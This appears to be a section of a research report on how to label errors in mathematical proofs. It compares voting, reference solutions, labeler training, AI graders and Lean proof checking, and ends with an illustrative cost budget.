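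Voting can't catch errors that nearly every labeler misses. If none of the labelers knows that a theorem has conditions, h is zero and every voting rule fails. If one of the three knows, a majority vote overrules that labeler, who could probably convince the others by explaining the conditions. Projects that ask for a reason with each flag can catch errors that a vote count would miss.

### Reference solutions

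*ProcessBench* gave its doctoral annotators reference solutions because they hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve. No known study has measured how much this kind of help improves people's step labels. The available measurements come from AI graders, and their results conflict.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tested 14 models on its 48 USAMO solutions, with and without the official solution and marking scheme. Including these materials raised the models' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the expert marks, by 0.06 on average. Without them, no model's kappa exceeded 0.53. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the materials because they often failed to follow the official solution and produced made-up content instead.

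Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving eight models the official solution had almost no effect on the accuracy of their correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and the gains were not statistically significant.

The conflict may arise because the tasks differ. A mark out of seven depends on how much of the proof the solver has completed, which is hard to judge without knowing what a complete proof looks like. Ma and colleagues also argue that a model has trouble judging a proof's progress without a reference or marking scheme. A verdict depends more on whether this proof contains a serious error, which another proof of the same theorem may not reveal. Step labeling is closer to giving a verdict, so a reference may help less with it. But a reference could help people more than it helps models, because a strong model can often solve the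 problem itself and may have seen the official solution in training.

A reference solution can also make graders unfair to other valid methods. Mahinpei and colleagues found that their o3-mini grader sometimes compared a student's work with the instructor's solution and gave a lower grade if the approach differed significantly. There is less evidence about human graders. Some of Uesato's labelers stayed too close to the reference when they wrote corrections, but nobody has counted how often human labelers reject a valid step because it differs from the reference.

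Gonzalez and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by telling their graders to give full credit for any complete proof, including one that took a different approach. *RefGrader* (2025) describes an automated alternative, in which a model groups several reference solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the proof it is grading. It then looks for errors in the proof itself and for contradictions with the reference. Human labelers could also check for contradictions, since two valid proofs can't contradict each other even if they take different approaches. This check is less useful when a solver invents a method that isn't in any of the references.

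### Training people to explain each line

Labelers who know enough to catch an error but don't look for it might improve with training. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves, using earlier lines or what they already knew. The researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough to two equal groups. One group spent about 20 minutes on slides that explained the technique, demonstrated it and included a practice proof. The other spent about 17 minutes reading about the history of right-angled triangles and answering questions on it.

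Everyone then read a proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 3, first silently and then commenting aloud on each line. They then took a 14-question comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. Graders did not know which group each student was in. Trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained ones.

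The students' comments suggest why the training helped. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations, compared with 5.8 in the other group. An average of 6.0 of their explanations used a definition or theorem that the proof did not state, compared with 3.2 in the other group. Readers have to do this to infer a missing warrant. In a second experiment, trained students moved their attention around the proof more often. In a third, 15 minutes spent studying the training during a lecture still improved students' comprehension 20 days later.

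These experiments measured how well students understood a valid proof, and none tested whether they could spot a flawed one. Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016) treat understanding a proof and spotting a flawed one as separate activities.

The training did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations, and trained students less often remarked that they didn't understand a line. These results are further reason for caution, because someone who gets better at supplying reasons might also supply a bad reason for a bad step and then accept the step with more confidence.

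The training could still help with errors like proving the converse instead of the original statement, which many students miss despite knowing enough to recognise it. It can't teach someone the conditions of a theorem they have never seen. A labeling project could test the training by giving it to a random half of its candidates before the entry test. At $20 an hour, the training would cost about $7 per person.

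### Notes and verdicts from AI models

The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* reported that o4-mini's notes on possible errors made them faster and more accurate, but Dekoninck and colleagues published no measurements of either effect. The model was instructed to leave the verdict to the judges.

Agreement between the judges and o4-mini did not change significantly once the judges had the notes. It should have risen if the notes had helped them catch many errors they would otherwise have missed. The notes may mainly have saved time, or the improvement may have been too small for this comparison to detect.

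An AI system can also take over the judging. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time in one attempt, and 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict of five attempts. Pairs of human judges had agreed on 90.4% of proofs. Because that figure comes from a different sample and each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, the results don't show whether GPT-5 or a human judge is better. If human labels are wrong 5% of the time and GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the judges', 90.8% agreement means that GPT-5 was right on about 95% of proofs, which is similar to a single judge's accuracy. If they share mistakes, both are less accurate than this. Running GPT-5 cost about 40 cents per proof.

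GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6% on 560 proofs of Putnam problems. Three of the four models that judged their own proofs were less accurate on them than on other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 matched only 76.9% of the human verdicts on its own proofs. A developer who uses the same model to write and label solutions may therefore miss the errors that model is most likely to make.

Models do less well when they have to give marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, no model reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with the official solution and marking scheme, while the two experts reached 0.76 with each other. The real gap is probably wider, because the researchers compared the models with the experts' consensus mark, which each expert would match more closely than the other expert's mark. In a more detailed comparison, three of the four models were too generous, and Gemini 3 Pro gave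 an average of 1.35 points too many. Taking the most common mark from 16 attempts by the same model raised agreement by only about 5% over a single attempt, so repeated attempts are a poor substitute for independent judges.

Some models are so lenient that they are nearly useless as filters. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of university-level proofs, while experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it also passed about 70% of those they failed.

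In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. The first two columns in the table show balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. The third column shows the score that *ProcessBench* uses, averaged over its four collections.

| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
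| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |

The newer models' *ProcessBench* scores are about what one would expect from o1-mini, even though the newer models are much better at mathematics. Something other than mathematical ability probably limits their scores, and the likely causes are disputed gold labels and different standards for missing justifications.

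Models can also help find mistakes in existing labels. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, four language models relabeled 640 short texts, and experts reviewed only the cases where the models' label differed from the original. These were 18% to 39% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and the experts judged the models' label correct in 28% to 62% of them. When the models' confidence was above 95%, over two-thirds of the original labels that differed from theirs were wrong. This method directs experts to likely mistakes, but they never see an error that both the original labeler and the models missed.

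### Labels from a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to label steps without human annotators. They gave Claude models theorem statements from existing Lean collections. The models wrote each proof as numbered steps and paired every step with Lean code, without feedback on whether the code worked. Lean then checked the steps in order, and every step from the first failure on counted as incorrect.

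A step can fail because either the mathematics or the code is wrong. A second model uses Lean's error message to judge which, and makes at most one attempt to repair faulty code. The finished collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps.

Lean's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances. In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 read 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues traced much of the problem to four categories of failure that mostly reflected faulty code, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. They removed every proof whose first failure fell into one of these categories.

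The filter only partly solved the problem. In each of the two largest remaining categories, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequalities, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. These categories made up about half of the remaining failures, so in roughly a fifth of the proofs still labeled incorrect, the step marked as the first error may be sound. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and Opus 5 could have overlooked real errors.

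Unlike Lean, human judges mostly err by accepting flawed proofs. A project could therefore trust Lean's acceptances and pay experts to check only its rejections, which make up about 40% of this collection.

Even with some wrong labels, the collection was useful for training. A small model trained on it outperformed the same model trained on PRM800K in four of five tests, scoring 72.8 against 63.1 on *Hard2Verify*. The exception was *ProcessBench*, where the PRM800K version scored higher, 83.0 to 74.9. The comparison doesn't isolate label quality, because the new collection contains proofs while PRM800K contains solutions with short final answers.

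Labeling with Lean also requires a problem that someone has already translated into Lean and a proof written alongside its code, so Lean can't check a solution that exists only in ordinary prose. Nor can it catch someone misreading a word problem, because the theorem is already in formal language.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held out 200 proofs for testing. All four models in the table above disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26. Either those labels are wrong or the models make the same mistakes, and a vote among the models could not determine which.

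### An illustrative budget

The pay, times and error rates in this example are assumptions. A developer has 1,000 solutions to competition problems, of which 600 reach a wrong answer and 400 the right one. Experts earn $100 an hour and non-specialists $20. Everyone takes 15 minutes per solution, so an expert's label costs $25 and a non-specialist's costs $5.

Having one expert label everything costs $25,000. Alternatively, two non-specialists could label each solution with a wrong answer, and experts could label only the solutions on which the two disagree and those with the right answer. If each non-specialist finds the first error 92% of the time and their wrong choices never match, they disagree on 92 of the 600 wrong-answer solutions.

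| Work | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-specialists label each wrong-answer solution | 1,200 | $6,000 |
| An expert settles each disagreement | 92 | $2,300 |
| An expert labels each right-answer solution | 400 | $10,000 |
| Total | 1,692 | $18,300 |

The mixed plan saves 27%, but the saving disappears if non-specialists take more than about 32 minutes per solution while experts still take 15.

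The mixed plan might even improve the labels for the wrong-answer solutions. An expert who finds the first error 95% of the time mislabels 30 of the 600, while the mixed plan mislabels only about 5, all among the disagreements. The estimate of 5 is optimistic, because disputed solutions are probably harder and non-specialists may make the same mistakes. If both non-specialists choose the same wrong step in 30 solutions, the mixed plan produces about 34 wrong labels and loses its advantage.

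Proofs usually have no final answer to sort them by, so this plan would send all of them to experts and save the developer nothing. Each proof also costs more to grade. The graders hired by Gonzalez and colleagues spent a combined 45 minutes or so on each proof, which would cost $75 at the assumed rate.

More than half of the mixed budget goes to the 400 right-answer solutions, so a cheaper way to label them is worth looking for. Suppose 80 of them are flawed and an expert misses 9% of flawed solutions, as the judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* may have done. Suppose also that non-specialists catch 41% of the errors, the low end of the range that fits the figures for Uesato's labelers, and flag 5% of correct solutions. Finally, assume an AI judge costs 40 cents per solution, catches 85% of errors and flags 15% of correct solutions.

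| Method for the 400 right-answer solutions | Cost | Flawed solutions missed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert labels each solution | $10,000 | 7 |
| Two non-specialists label each, and an expert settles disagreements | about $5,700 | 31 |
| An AI judge reads each, and an expert checks its flags | about $3,100 | 18 |

On these assumptions, using experts throughout instead of using non-specialists first costs about $180 for each extra flawed solution caught. The AI judge is cheaper and more accurate than the non-specialists. But the ranking depends heavily on the share of errors the non-specialists catch, which nobody has measured on solutions with right answers. If they catch 80% instead of 41%, and still err independently, two of them plus an expert miss about 6 of the 80 flawed solutions, slightly fewer than an expert working alone, at little more than half the price.
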